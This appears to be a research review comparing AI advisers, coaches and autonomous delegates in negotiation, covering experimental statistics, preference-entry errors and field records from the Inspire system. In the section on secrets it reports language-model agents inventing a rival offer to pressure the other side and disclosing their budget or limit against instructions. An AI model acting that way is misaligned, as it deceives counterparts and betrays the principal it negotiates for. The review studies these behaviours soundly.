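The first row of the table shows how much of the largest possible surplus each group captured.

| | No AI | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum surplus | 0.537 | 0.543 | 0.563 | 0.621 |
| Difference from no AI | | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.084 |
| p-value before correction | | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.033 |
| Offers made with the AI | | 55% | 43% | 49% |
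| Answers made with the AI | | 29% | 27% | 26% |
| Participants' choice for another game | 21% | 44% | 15% | 19% |

If the delegate had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in thirty. But testing three roles makes a chance finding more likely, and when Zhu and colleagues corrected for this, the p-value rose to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The adviser's result is just as uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.08, so the adviser may have helped almost as much as the delegate appears to have.

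The paper also reports individual gains of 0.028 with the delegate and 0.002 with the adviser. These are the group gains divided by three, so they are not separate evidence that the delegate helped the people who used it.

The groups without AI came from Qian and colleagues' earlier study. Recruitment, pay and rules were the same, but any other difference between the two sets of people would look like an effect of the AI. Practice could also have affected the results. The new groups averaged 0.56 in their first and second games and 0.61 in their third. This increase is more than half the size of the delegate effect, but it may be due to chance. The random order stops practice from favouring one role over another, but practice could still raise the averages for all three roles above those of the groups without AI, who had less of it.

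The same groups used both the delegate and the adviser, so comparing the two directly avoids the old baseline. The difference is 0.078. In one of the paper's supplementary analyses, it is 0.030 per player (p = 0.28), but that analysis adjusts for how often people used the AI, and its estimate strictly applies to games in which no opponent used the AI to make an offer, which is a case of little interest.

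By a rough calculation, the evidence that the delegate beat the adviser may be stronger than the evidence that it beat having no AI. Judging by the paper's comparisons of first, second and third games, the difference between two games played by the same groups has a standard error of about 0.03. The gap of 0.078 between the delegate and the adviser is about two and a half times that. If there were no real difference between them, chance would produce a gap at least that large in only one or two of every hundred experiments.

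### What the participants preferred

Many of those who preferred the adviser mentioned control, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that these participants were willing to give up some money to keep it.

That is probably too strong. Each participant played one game in each role, with randomly assigned chip values, and could hardly have worked out which role earned them the most. In another experiment, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people chose between two AI agents that had learned their preferences in different ways. Most people followed their expectations, with 82 per cent picking an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other. But those expectations were poor, and only 56 per cent picked the agent that represented them better, which was not significantly more than chance.

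People do seem somewhat reluctant to hand over control. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people which of three AI advisers they would use for new tasks. In 12 per cent of cases they would not consult any of the three, and in 38 per cent they would not let any of them act. The tasks were hypothetical and followed a set of moral dilemmas, so the figures may not carry over to bargaining. In the chip game, people made 49 per cent of their offers with the delegate and 55 per cent with the adviser, so their behaviour differed much less between the two roles than the survey respondents' answers did.

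The experiment provides little evidence about satisfaction or effort. Participants rated their satisfaction with each role, but the paper shows the ratings only in charts, without averages. The question about mental effort covered the whole session, so the answers can't be used to compare the roles. On a five-point scale, people who wanted no AI next time rated their effort at 2.7 on average, while the averages for those who chose one of the roles were between 3.3 and 3.5. Perhaps people who found the game easy saw no need for help.

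### Did people spoil good advice?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to a "human filter". The model tended to propose large, uneven trades, such as six blue chips for four red ones, that left both sides better off. People often made these suggestions more cautious or ignored them. They sent the adviser's offers unchanged 71 per cent of the time. With the coach, they kept their own draft offer 70 per cent of the time and their draft answer 96 per cent of the time, even when the model recommended something else. The delegate's moves always went ahead without human changes. The explanation is plausible, because unused advice was also a problem with older support systems.

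But the filter looks too small to explain the whole gap. People used the adviser for 55 per cent of their offers and left 71 per cent of those unedited, so about 39 per cent of all offers in adviser games came unedited from the model. In delegate games the figure was 49 per cent, which amounts to less than one extra unedited offer in a game of nine offers. In games without AI, the average offer added 0.537 ÷ 9 = 0.06 to the group's result, counting offers that nobody accepted. Even if an unedited offer from the model were worth twice as much, the extra ones would explain only about 0.05 of the 0.078 gap.

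Accepted offers made with AI created about the same joint surplus in adviser games as in delegate games. But accepted trades made without AI created an average surplus of $3.11 in delegate games, significantly more than in adviser or coach games. That is close to the $3.20 that Zhu and colleagues give for delegate games as a whole. A filter on the model's suggestions cannot directly explain this difference, because these offers were made without the model.

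People may have copied the bold offers they received from delegates, or good early trades may have left everyone with better chips to trade later. The people who chose to make their own offers in delegate games may also have been better players than those who did so in adviser games. The published results do not separate these explanations.

Groups also traded more often with the delegate. Each role produced 729 offers (81 groups, nine offers each), and the paper's acceptance rates imply about 324 trades with the adviser, 352 with the delegate and 372 with the coach. The delegate groups therefore made about 9 per cent more trades than the adviser groups and earned 14 per cent more surplus, so more than half of the gap comes from the number of trades and the rest from their value. (The coach groups traded most of all but gained less from each trade.)

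The filter could still explain part of this difference. Other players accepted 46 per cent of the delegate's offers but only 40 per cent of those made with the adviser, and about half of all manual offers in both kinds of game. Editing may have made the adviser's offers less attractive, though the gap between 40 and 46 per cent could easily be chance. If people were editing the offers to be fairer, as the researchers suggest, others should have accepted them more often. The paper's latest version presents these rates as showing how AI users answered other people's offers. That can't be right if the counts are correct, because they add up to 729 for each role and there were twice as many answers as offers.

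Time pressure is another possible explanation. Players had 60 seconds for each turn, and the model took 10.55 seconds on average to respond. With the delegate, a player could press the button and wait. With the adviser, the player had to wait, read the suggestion, think about it and send something before time ran out. The coach left even less time, since drafting, waiting, reading and redrafting took 35 to 40 seconds. Zhu and colleagues accept that the time limit may have pushed people towards quick manual moves. Players still used the adviser more than the delegate, but the limit may have affected what they did with the advice. A buyer with a day to consider a contract would not have this problem.

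### Gains for people who did not delegate

Some players in delegate games never used the delegate to make an offer. They did better than those who did. Non-users averaged 0.218 of the maximum surplus and users 0.201, compared with 0.179 for players in the groups without AI. Zhu and colleagues divide the average gain per player into two parts:

$$\Delta = p\,(\bar Y_{\text{user}} - \bar Y_{\text{base}}) + (1-p)\,(\bar Y_{\text{non}} - \bar Y_{\text{base}})$$

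Here $p$ is the share of players who used the delegate, which is about 0.65 based on the other figures. The users contributed 0.65 × 0.022 = 0.014 and the non-users 0.35 × 0.039 = 0.014, so half of the benefit went to people who had not delegated. The researchers call this market-making, in which a delegate makes good offers that anybody can accept. The players who received the delegate's accepted offers gained significantly more than those who received accepted manual offers, while the players who sent the delegate's offers gave up a little to get the deal.

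This is good for joint gain but less encouraging for a principal, because on these figures a principal does best without a delegate in a game where someone else uses one. The figures are uncertain, though. The p-value is 0.15 for the users' gain, and 0.054 before correction and 0.16 after it for the non-users' gain. Players also chose whether to use the help, and good players may be more likely to turn it down. Still, non-users in adviser games averaged only 0.162, so self-selection would have to work differently in adviser and delegate games to explain the whole pattern.

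If about three in ten players in adviser games were non-users, those averages imply that the adviser's users averaged about 0.19, only 0.01 less than the delegate's users. Non-users averaged 0.056 less with the adviser than with the delegate. Most of the gap between adviser and delegate therefore arose among people who never used the AI to make an offer. If the filter hurt them, it did so only through the offers they received from others.

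According to the paper's abstract, people who delegated gained 0.043, about one and a half times the average for everyone with access. This equals the average gain, 0.028, divided by the 65 per cent who used the delegate. The calculation assumes that non-users gained nothing, but Zhu and colleagues argue that non-users gained a good deal. They also concede that the estimate mixes the effect of delegating with the effect of other people's delegates. The plain comparison, a gain of 0.022 for users, is the safer figure.

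All these gains arose while the AI was hidden, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the gains might vanish if players knew who was using it. Access to the delegate raised the average player's earnings by 16 per cent (0.028 ÷ 0.179). In Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game, the penalty for being labelled AI was about 18 per cent. The two games differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, but a penalty of that size could cancel the whole benefit.

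### How the result compares with other tasks

Outside negotiation, researchers have often compared people, AI and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than a hundred experiments and reported the results in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People working with AI did 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), they did 0.64 better than people without AI.

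The results depended most on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. The combination beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Combinations did worse mainly on tasks that involved making decisions, and better on tasks that involved creating content. Negotiation involves both, since someone has to compose an offer and someone has to decide whether to accept it.

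Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the newer ones, from 2022 and 2023, showed no overall effect in either direction. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis in October 2026 with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the first analysis, and still found a loss. People with AI beat people without it by 0.53, but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35.

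The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone. The results also vary so much between experiments that the average poorly predicts the result for any one task. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and humans checked only a small part of their work. But the main pattern is the same in both analyses, even though they share little evidence.

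In the chip game, the standard deviation of a group's result was about 0.21, so the adviser groups fell short of the delegate groups by 0.37 standard deviations, very close to the average loss. People made half of the offers in the delegate games themselves, so full delegation might have widened the gap. The adviser groups beat the groups without AI by only 0.03, compared with about 0.5 expected from the average experiment. The adviser's failure is therefore more puzzling than the delegate's success, particularly as advice improved the deals in most of the experiments with support systems. Possible reasons are the time limit, the low rate of use and unusually strong participants in the earlier study.

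No replication of the chip experiment seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and other direct comparisons come from different fields. *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) tested an AI that steers a surgical robot through a laboratory model of blood vessels. The AI succeeded in 23 per cent of attempts on its own. When clinicians supervised it or chose which sections it would handle, several arrangements succeeded in 92 to 97 per cent of attempts, as good as or better than clinicians controlling the robot directly. The chip experiment used a model that its designers knew to be better than people at the game. A principal with a weaker negotiating agent should expect a result closer to the robot study's, in which the AI did much better with human involvement than alone.

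The theoretical paper *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) compares an AI assistant that recommends two products with an agent that picks the best one itself. The agent avoids the errors that shoppers make when they compare the two, but sellers change their prices in response, so shoppers do not necessarily end up better off. The players in the chip game could not adapt in this way because they did not know that the delegates were there.

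### Delegation with a veto window

Zhu and colleagues propose a middle design called bounded delegation. The principal sets limits beforehand, such as a minimum gain from each trade, a maximum number of chips to offer and colours that the delegate must never give away. The model chooses a move, and ordinary code checks it against those limits. If the move passes, the principal has between 5 and 30 seconds to veto it, with 15 as the default. Without a veto, the move goes ahead.

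If a player is busy or unsure, this design sends the model's offer, whereas a player with an adviser would send nothing or make a hasty offer. It should also make people at least a little more willing to delegate. In a survey by the marketing firm RTB House, reported by Retail Dive, 42 per cent of American millennials said they would let an AI agent buy things for them within a $250 budget if they could return the goods within a week. About a third would do so without that option.

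Nobody has tested the design in a negotiation, and it could fail in two opposite ways. People might veto the same bold offers that they now edit, which would restore the filter, or they might stop checking the offers at all. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle the permissions of AI agents, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Silence is even harder to interpret than approval, since a principal who lets the countdown expire may have agreed with the offer or may not have seen it.

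An agent can save people's attention by asking for it only when a move looks doubtful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a model reviewed 18 actions of a simulated agent. It allowed eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the agent's task. A delegate could use a similar check to decide which offers need a person's approval.

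The limits set beforehand are only as good as the preferences the principal entered. If the machine buyer had swapped the points for delivery and warranty, as in the earlier example, a minimum of 40 points would not stop the delegate from accepting slow delivery. Only the veto could stop that deal, and the buyer would have to notice the words "slow delivery" within 15 seconds to use it.

### What a better trial would look like

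A decisive trial would recruit its group without AI at the same time as the others. It would stop the clock while the model was working, so that the model's slowness no longer put the adviser and coach at a disadvantage. It would also need more people. If the delegate's true effect is 0.084, it would need roughly 190 groups in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect after correcting for three comparisons. It would need more groups if the true effect is smaller, which is common when a first estimate only just reaches significance.

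The most useful change would be to have the model work out a move on every turn in every condition, even when nobody sees it. The researchers could then decide at random whether to carry out the move, show it to the player or keep it hidden. This would show how much each override helped or hurt the player, and would distinguish overriding the model from not asking for its help. Gor, Sung and colleagues made a similar distinction for question answering in *AI, Take the Wheel*, where the same users sometimes delegated without seeing the AI's answer and sometimes judged an answer it had suggested.

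Half of the groups should know who is using AI, because most real counterparts will find out sooner or later. Some players should also receive information that the model lacks, such as a tip that one colour is about to lose value. Otherwise, as in the older experiments on advice, players will rarely have good grounds to override the model, and the trial will again find that people should leave the decisions to it.

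## Measured errors of advised people and of autonomous agents

A player who overrides a recommendation may be preventing a mistake or making one. Negotiators can make at least five kinds of mistake: entering the wrong preferences, accepting a deal worth less than their reservation value, settling for a dominated deal (one that is not Pareto-efficient), missing a deal that both sides should have wanted, and giving away a secret such as their limit. Each experiment measures one or two of these, usually in either people or software, so there is no overall error rate to compare. It makes more sense to consider each mistake separately and ask who could have noticed it.

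### Preferences entered wrongly

Most of the evidence on preference errors comes from people, who make many of them. *The Accuracy of Symmetric Negotiation Support Based on Scoring Systems* (Wachowicz and Roszkowska, 2018) describes a negotiation that students in Europe, Asia and Canada carried out in Inspire in 2015 and 2016. Each student represented either a musician or an entertainment company. The two sides had to agree on the number of concerts, the number of songs, the royalties and a signing bonus, which made 240 possible packages. Each student read what their side wanted, in words and in a diagram of circles or bars, and turned it into points for Inspire to use.

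The students had five rankings to get right: the four issues by importance, and the options within each issue. Of the 335 students who represented the musician, only 74 (22 per cent) got all five right, and about 7 per cent got none right. A student only had to see that one bar was longer than another, which didn't require any arithmetic.

A second measure adds up the misplaced points:

$$CI = \sum_i |w_i - w'_i| + \sum_i w_i \sum_j |v_{ij} - v'_{ij}|$$

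Here $w_i$ is the true weight of issue $i$, $v_{ij}$ is the true value of its option $j$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and the primed letters are what the student entered. If the machine buyer accidentally swaps the weights of delivery and warranty, the first sum is 0 + 30 + 30 = 60 and the second is zero, because the options within each issue are still in order. The ranking measure counts three of this buyer's four rankings as correct, which makes the error seem much smaller than 60 misplaced points does.

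The students had most trouble ranking the issues, which only about 31 per cent did correctly. The design was partly to blame, because two of the issues were equally important and Inspire listed the last two in a different order from the description. Kersten, Roszkowska and Wachowicz (2018) found that Inspire users relied on mental shortcuts when preparing their scores, and concluded that users needed better tools for this step. Users could instead rank a few complete packages and let the software calculate the points. Wachowicz and Roszkowska simulated this method with Inspire data. On average, its recommendations were no better than those from direct ratings, and it found the truly fair package less often.

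Wrong scores made students misread the talks. By one way of measuring the circles, students who had at most one ranking wrong correctly told concessions from retreats in 93 per cent of moves, compared with 83 per cent for students who had two or three wrong. The effect on the deals was weaker. Accurate students generally got somewhat better deals for the musician, but most of the differences could easily be due to chance. At least half of the deals were among the same five packages, which left little room for the scores to affect the outcome. Wachowicz and Roszkowska report that inaccurate scores significantly affected the quality of contracts in earlier Inspire experiments.

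How the principal communicates preferences also matters. In an Inspire experiment that Kersten and others published in 2010, some negotiators received their principal's preferences as numbers as well as in words and pictures. With the numbers, people who used the scoring tools got significantly better results than people without the tools, but the tools made no difference when the numbers were missing. When these negotiators scored their deals, their scores differed from the principal's with a standard deviation of about 15 points out of 100. In the machine example, 15 points is the difference between the even split and the 65–65 package.

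A wrong score can also disable a safeguard. Suppose the buyer with the swapped weights agrees to the even split. Inspire then has weights of 50, 10 and 40 for both the buyer and the seller. With those weights, every point one side gains is a point the other loses, so all 27 packages look efficient. Inspire would end the negotiation there and never propose the package worth 65 to each side.

### What a delegate would do with the swapped weights

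A delegate given the same wrong weights accepts any package that it scores at 40 or more, the buyer's reservation value. The seller also needs at least 40. The delegate misjudges seven packages that the seller would accept.

| Package (price, delivery, warranty) | True value to buyer | Score with swapped weights | Value to seller | Delegate's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, fast, short | 65 | 35 | 65 | Refuses |
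| Middle, middle, short | 45 | 30 | 70 | Refuses |
| High, fast, middle | 45 | 30 | 70 | Refuses |
| High, fast, short | 40 | 10 | 90 | Refuses |
| Middle, slow, middle | 30 | 45 | 55 | Accepts |
| High, middle, long | 30 | 45 | 55 | Accepts |
| High, slow, long | 10 | 40 | 60 | Accepts |

Ten packages are actually acceptable to both sides, but the delegate turns down four of them, including the best one for the two sides combined. It would also sign three deals that leave the buyer worse off than walking away. In one of these, the buyer pays the highest price for the slowest delivery and gets only a warranty they hardly care about in return.

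An advised buyer might question a score of 35 for a package they like, or might assume the program calculated it correctly. The Inspire results are only weak evidence about which is more likely. Students with bad scores still got deals of roughly normal value, which could be because they partly ignored the scores or because their counterparts steered everyone towards the same few packages.

The experiments on language-model agents mostly avoid this type of error because researchers give the agents their limits or payoffs directly. This makes the agents look slightly better than they would in real use, where they would have to turn a principal's description into something they can act on. The students had to do this, and most of them got part of it wrong.

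### Deals the agent should have refused

Accepting a deal below the reservation value is the easiest error to count. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025; not the team behind the three-role trial) had nine language models negotiate the prices of electronic devices, vehicles and real estate. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer was instructed to reject any price above its budget. Budgets ranged from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost, and at that lowest budget the only right outcome was no deal.

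| Model | Buyer exceeded budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The rates in the table are averages over all five budgets. No buyer exceeded a budget at or above the retail price, so the rates for tight budgets must have been higher. Weak agents are therefore most likely to overspend for the people who can't afford it. When the budget was below the seller's cost, Qwen2.5-7B as the seller sold at a loss almost 18.5 per cent of the time.

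Stronger models generally broke the rules less often, but GPT-4o-mini has the best budget record in the table, perhaps partly because it closed relatively few deals.

The same model did far worse in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, where GPT-4o-mini accepted loss-making contracts as the buyer in 33.9 per cent of negotiations. The difference probably lies in the calculation. In the consumer game, the buyer only had to compare a price with a budget. In the supply-chain game, the two sides agreed on a quantity and a total payment, and the buyer had to work out its expected profit from uncertain demand:

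$$\pi_B = 60 \cdot E[\min(D, q)] - T$$

Suppose a buyer resells units for $60 each, demand is normally distributed with a mean of 80 units and a standard deviation of 10, and the buyer orders 80 units for $4,700. Expected sales are about 76 units, because the buyer sells fewer than 80 when demand is low and can't sell more than 80 when it is high. Expected revenue is therefore about $4,560, so the buyer has accepted an expected loss of about $140. A buyer who assumed that all 80 units would sell would expect revenue of $4,800 and a profit of $100. Mistakes about revenue accounted for 109 of the 138 loss-making deals. Sellers only have to check that the payment covers a cost of $30 per unit, and they went wrong in 1.4 per cent of negotiations, compared with 5.1 per cent for buyers.

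The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The older or smaller baseline models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6 per cent, and the three flagships (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) in none. The rates differed most sharply between models that reason before they answer and models that do not. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only baseline model that reasons, accepted such contracts in 2.9 per cent of negotiations, compared with 36.2 and 20.0 per cent for the other two. Those two are also the oldest models in the study, so age may partly explain the difference.

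The flagship models made no errors in 720 negotiations in which each bargained with a copy of itself, a result compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.4 per cent. When they negotiated with each other, three of 1,440 deals lost money for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which are unlikely to break a clearly stated limit more often.

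### Secrets and first numbers

A buyer's agent can stay within its budget and still overpay. In the consumer game, some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price, even though they knew what it was. The sellers had asked about the budget early in the conversation, and the buyers had disclosed it despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary. The sellers then quoted a price close to that figure. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the DeepSeek models never overpaid like this, but GPT-4o-mini did, despite its good record of staying within budget.

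Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with larger budgets bargained less hard. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points larger at the smallest budget than at the largest. Part of this difference arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to make a valid deal. Comparing only budgets above the retail price would be fairer.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared agents with people in the sale of a house listed at $240,000. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would take $225,000, and neither knew the other's limit. People typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. Four small OpenAI models each negotiated the same sale against a copy of itself 100 times. GPT-4.1-nano typically settled at $228,500 and o4-mini at $226,300. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the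 whole gain. Sellers running on three of the four models often disclosed their limit early, against their instructions, which gives a buyer little reason to offer more.

The paper's best-known claim is that the models "anchor" at the extremes of the bargaining range while people start near the middle. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. The anchor is taken from a curve fitted to all of a negotiator's offers, although the results section describes it as the opening offer. It is $230,500 for human buyers and $229,500 for human sellers. If these were opening offers, buyers would have started above sellers and had nothing left to negotiate. The human figures therefore probably measure where offers ended up rather than where they began.

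The models also responded poorly to bargaining power. With full information about the house, GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000, the buyer's limit, whether the seller was strong, the seller was weak or the buyer was strong. Some agents made up an alternative offer to pressure the other side. In the basic version with free conversation, o4-mini did this in 7 per cent of cases and people in 3 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but four small models from one company are not enough to establish that, and the supply-chain results suggest the opposite.

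A support system can draft an equally careless message, but any secret in it stays private until the buyer sends it. An autonomous agent's message has already reached the seller by the time the buyer reads it, so a veto on the final deal comes too late to protect the secret.

### Knowing what the other side wants

More capable models make a less obvious mistake. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery, model, warranty and servicing. In some conditions, one or both agents received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, which, like Qwen3-235B, dates from 2025.

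Agents informed of the other side's preferences soon identified its priorities in their written reasoning, mostly correctly. But when only the seller was informed, the buyer's average result rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402, on a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is the ideal deal. The seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but the information did not help the seller, who used it to please the buyer and asked for too little in return.

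In the machine example, a seller's agent that learns how much the buyer values delivery might improve the even split by offering fast delivery. The buyer would then get 70 points and the seller 45. An agent that used the information properly would offer fast delivery only in exchange for a short warranty, and both would get 65.

The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. The researchers then made the agents write down, before every offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. Each offer looked more sensible, but the deals came no closer to being efficient, and informed agents failed to agree in 20 per cent of negotiations, up from 13 per cent.

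Every failure to agree was a real loss here, because the reservation value was that of the worst possible contract. The failure rates are rough, since the same uninformed agents without a trading plan failed 13 per cent of the time in one batch and 5 per cent in another. In the supply-chain game, only 1.1 per cent of negotiations ended without a deal. About 20 per cent of the students who represented the musician on Inspire never reached an agreement, but they had five days, a counterpart in another country and other coursework. Software adds the error of not giving up. In the consumer game, weak buyers with low budgets often kept haggling until the 30-round limit after the seller had stated its lowest price.

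The supply-chain agents captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gain. Most of the missing 4.6 points came from dominated deals, which were profitable for both sides but had poor terms. These accounted for 2.9 points, missed deals for 1.1 and loss-making deals for 0.6. People with scoring software also miss possible gains. Even in the best group of Inspire students, only about two-thirds of the deals were efficient.

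The agents were also slow to agree, taking an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the perfect Bayesian equilibrium that *When LLM Agents Negotiate* uses as its theoretical benchmark. When the researchers applied the penalty for delay written into the prompts, the agents lost about a third of the possible gain. But a round between two programs takes seconds, and the researchers treat the loss figure as a stress test.

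The division of the gain is a bigger concern for a principal. When the seller could wait and the buyer could not, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13 per cent of the gain, but buyers' agents got 40 per cent. When the buyer had the advantage, its equilibrium share was 91 per cent, but its agents got 71 per cent. With all nine models, the split was closer to even than the equilibrium, so a principal in a strong position would lose part of that advantage by delegating. A principal negotiating in person might well give up some of it too, out of fairness, but that would at least be the principal's own choice.

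### Who catches the mistake

Human review can stop a bad deal, but a reviewer also throws out some good ones. Let $e$ be the share of an agent's deals that are bad, $c$ the share of those that a reviewer catches, $L$ the loss from a bad deal, $f$ the share of good deals that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and $G$ the gain from a good deal. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, review is worthwhile if

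$$e\,c\,L > (1-e)\,f\,G.$$

In the machine example, a good deal is worth 65 points, 25 more than walking away, and a bad deal is worth 30, 10 less than walking away. Suppose the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the bad deals and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones. If 19.2 per cent of the deals are bad, as with the baseline supply-chain models, review raises the average result by about half a point per deal. If 0.6 per cent are bad, as with the middle tier, review lowers it by about 1.2 points.

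The answer changes if a bad deal could ruin the firm, or if the reviewer can send a deal back for more bargaining instead of rejecting it. The 5 per cent figure may be optimistic, because people in the three-role trial changed almost three in ten of the offers they sent with the adviser's help.

Code is better than a person at enforcing a clear numerical limit, because a person can tire or judge a good offer too bold. The supply-chain researchers recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. They deliberately left out the approval rules and human sign-off that firms normally use with such agents, so their error rates apply to agents without those safeguards.

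Code that uses the buyer's swapped weights will still approve all three bad deals in the earlier table, so those deals need a reviewer who reads the terms. But a reviewer who sees only finished deals won't see the 65-point package, because the delegate refused it. A person using an adviser sees the offer and can accept it whatever its score.

Delegation also changes how mistakes cluster. If 1,000 contracts are each negotiated by a different person with a 5 per cent chance of a serious mistake, about 50 will be bad, and almost certainly between 30 and 70. If one agent negotiates all 1,000, and there is a 5 per cent chance that its instructions contain a flaw that spoils every deal, the expected number is still 50, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000. A counterpart who discovers that the agent reveals its budget when asked can also ask in every later negotiation.

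A flaw shared by autonomous agents is easier to find and fix than scattered human mistakes, because the same odd term keeps appearing in the records and one correction fixes all later deals. Advisory software with the wrong weights also repeats its mistake to every person who uses it. The resulting deals will vary only if some of those people disagree with the software, and if it is usually right, most of their disagreements will be mistakes.

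## Records from systems in use

In most experiments on negotiation software, the researchers decide what each side wants and when the talks end. Records from systems in use show what people do when they set their own preferences or trade their own goods. These records can show that an arrangement works, how often it fails and roughly what it costs. But they rarely include a comparable group that negotiated another way, so they usually can't show whether support or delegation gives better deals.

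### Ten years of Inspire

Between July 1996 and April 1997, users started 281 negotiations on Inspire. In *Negotiation Via the World Wide Web*, Kersten and Noronha (1997) excluded 86 of these, mostly because someone had signed up but never begun. That left 390 people in 195 negotiations. Inspire's users were born in 55 countries and lived in 22.

Of the 390 negotiators, 228 (59 per cent) reached an agreement, but 54 per cent of those agreements were inefficient, so only about 27 per cent of the negotiators reached an efficient one. The paper's text gives 59 per cent as the share who reached an efficient agreement, but its table shows that this is the share who reached any agreement. Kersten and Noronha thought the software had helped, but they had no group negotiating the same case without it.

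Nastase (2006), in *Concession Curve Analysis for Inspire Negotiations*, counted 3,063 negotiations, of which 1,626 (53 per cent) ended in agreement and 769 (25 per cent) failed. In the remaining 668, one party was unresponsive. Excluding these raises the agreement rate to 68 per cent.

Nastase also tried to predict the outcome from how the value of each user's offers rose and fell, using a program that learns decision rules from examples. Its predictions were right 74 to 76 per cent of the time, but 72 to 75 per cent of the cases in the data were successes, so a program that always predicted agreement would have done almost as well. The rules also identified at most about a quarter of the failures, so a support system that used them to warn people of a coming breakdown would miss most of them.

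### Turning down a better deal

In the first group of Inspire users, 82 per cent of those who reached an inefficient deal did not let the system look for a better one in the post-settlement stage, although they could still have kept their original deal afterwards.

Cray and Kersten found much the same in a larger sample that partly overlaps the first. Of 528 users who reached an agreement between December 1996 and September 1998, 318 had an inefficient one, and only 66 of those (21 per cent) entered the post-settlement stage. About 39 per cent of the 66 still did not choose an efficient package, so the stage led to an efficient deal for about 40 of the 318.

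Some of this reluctance may come from Inspire's rules. The system searches only if both parties agree, so a willing user whose counterpart said no may appear in the records as someone who refused. If the two decide independently, a rate of 21 per cent would mean that about 46 per cent of users were willing, which is still less than half.

Among those who stayed out of the post-settlement stage, 65 per cent had called the scores very or extremely useful, compared with 60 per cent of those who entered it, so indifference to the scores does not seem to explain why people stayed out. Cray and Kersten also found no link between staying out and how friendly the counterpart seemed, how many messages the user sent or how much time was left before the deadline.

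People who entered the stage had made more offers, and had more often sent a message along with an offer, than those who did not. Cray and Kersten suggest that exchanging offers builds momentum, which makes it natural to continue. They also mention an opposite explanation, that many offers are a sign of difficult talks and an agreement that neither side much likes. The logs are consistent with both explanations, and with a third, that some users were just more diligent and did more of everything.

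Users may also have refused for reasons that the logs could not show. A user may doubt that the scores are accurate enough to justify reopening a deal, and the high rate of preference errors on Inspire suggests that this doubt is often reasonable. Someone who sees only their own score may suspect that the new package helps the other side more. Reopening the talks also takes effort, and these users earned nothing extra for a better deal.

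The proposals also reveal information about the parties' preferences. Suppose the buyer and seller of the machine have agreed on the middle setting for every issue, and Inspire proposes fast delivery with a short warranty at the same price. The buyer can infer that the seller cares at least as much about the warranty as about delivery, and could use this when they negotiate the next contract. Kersten and Noronha expected parties to use such features less in sensitive negotiations, because both have to trust a third party with their preferences.

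An autonomous negotiator instructed to accept any package that scores higher would have agreed every time. That would have been the right choice when the scores were accurate, but if a user had entered the wrong preferences, the agent could have replaced a decent deal with a worse one.

### Students, managers in training and other users

Most Inspire users were students, many of them in Canada, Hong Kong and Finland. The Indian users were managers and engineers on executive courses. Nobody paid the participants or graded them on their results. Most of those who dropped out had come across Inspire on the web, so the negotiations that continued came mainly from people using it for a course.

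*Negotiation and the Web* (Kersten and Noronha, 1998) reports answers from about 200 users who stayed with Inspire. Ninety per cent said they would use it or a similar system to practise, 83 per cent to prepare for a real negotiation and 61 per cent to conduct one. All 15 Indian managers and engineers who replied would use it for practice and preparation, but only 47 per cent would use it for the negotiation itself. That group is tiny, but it is closer to the likely buyers of such software than a class of students is.

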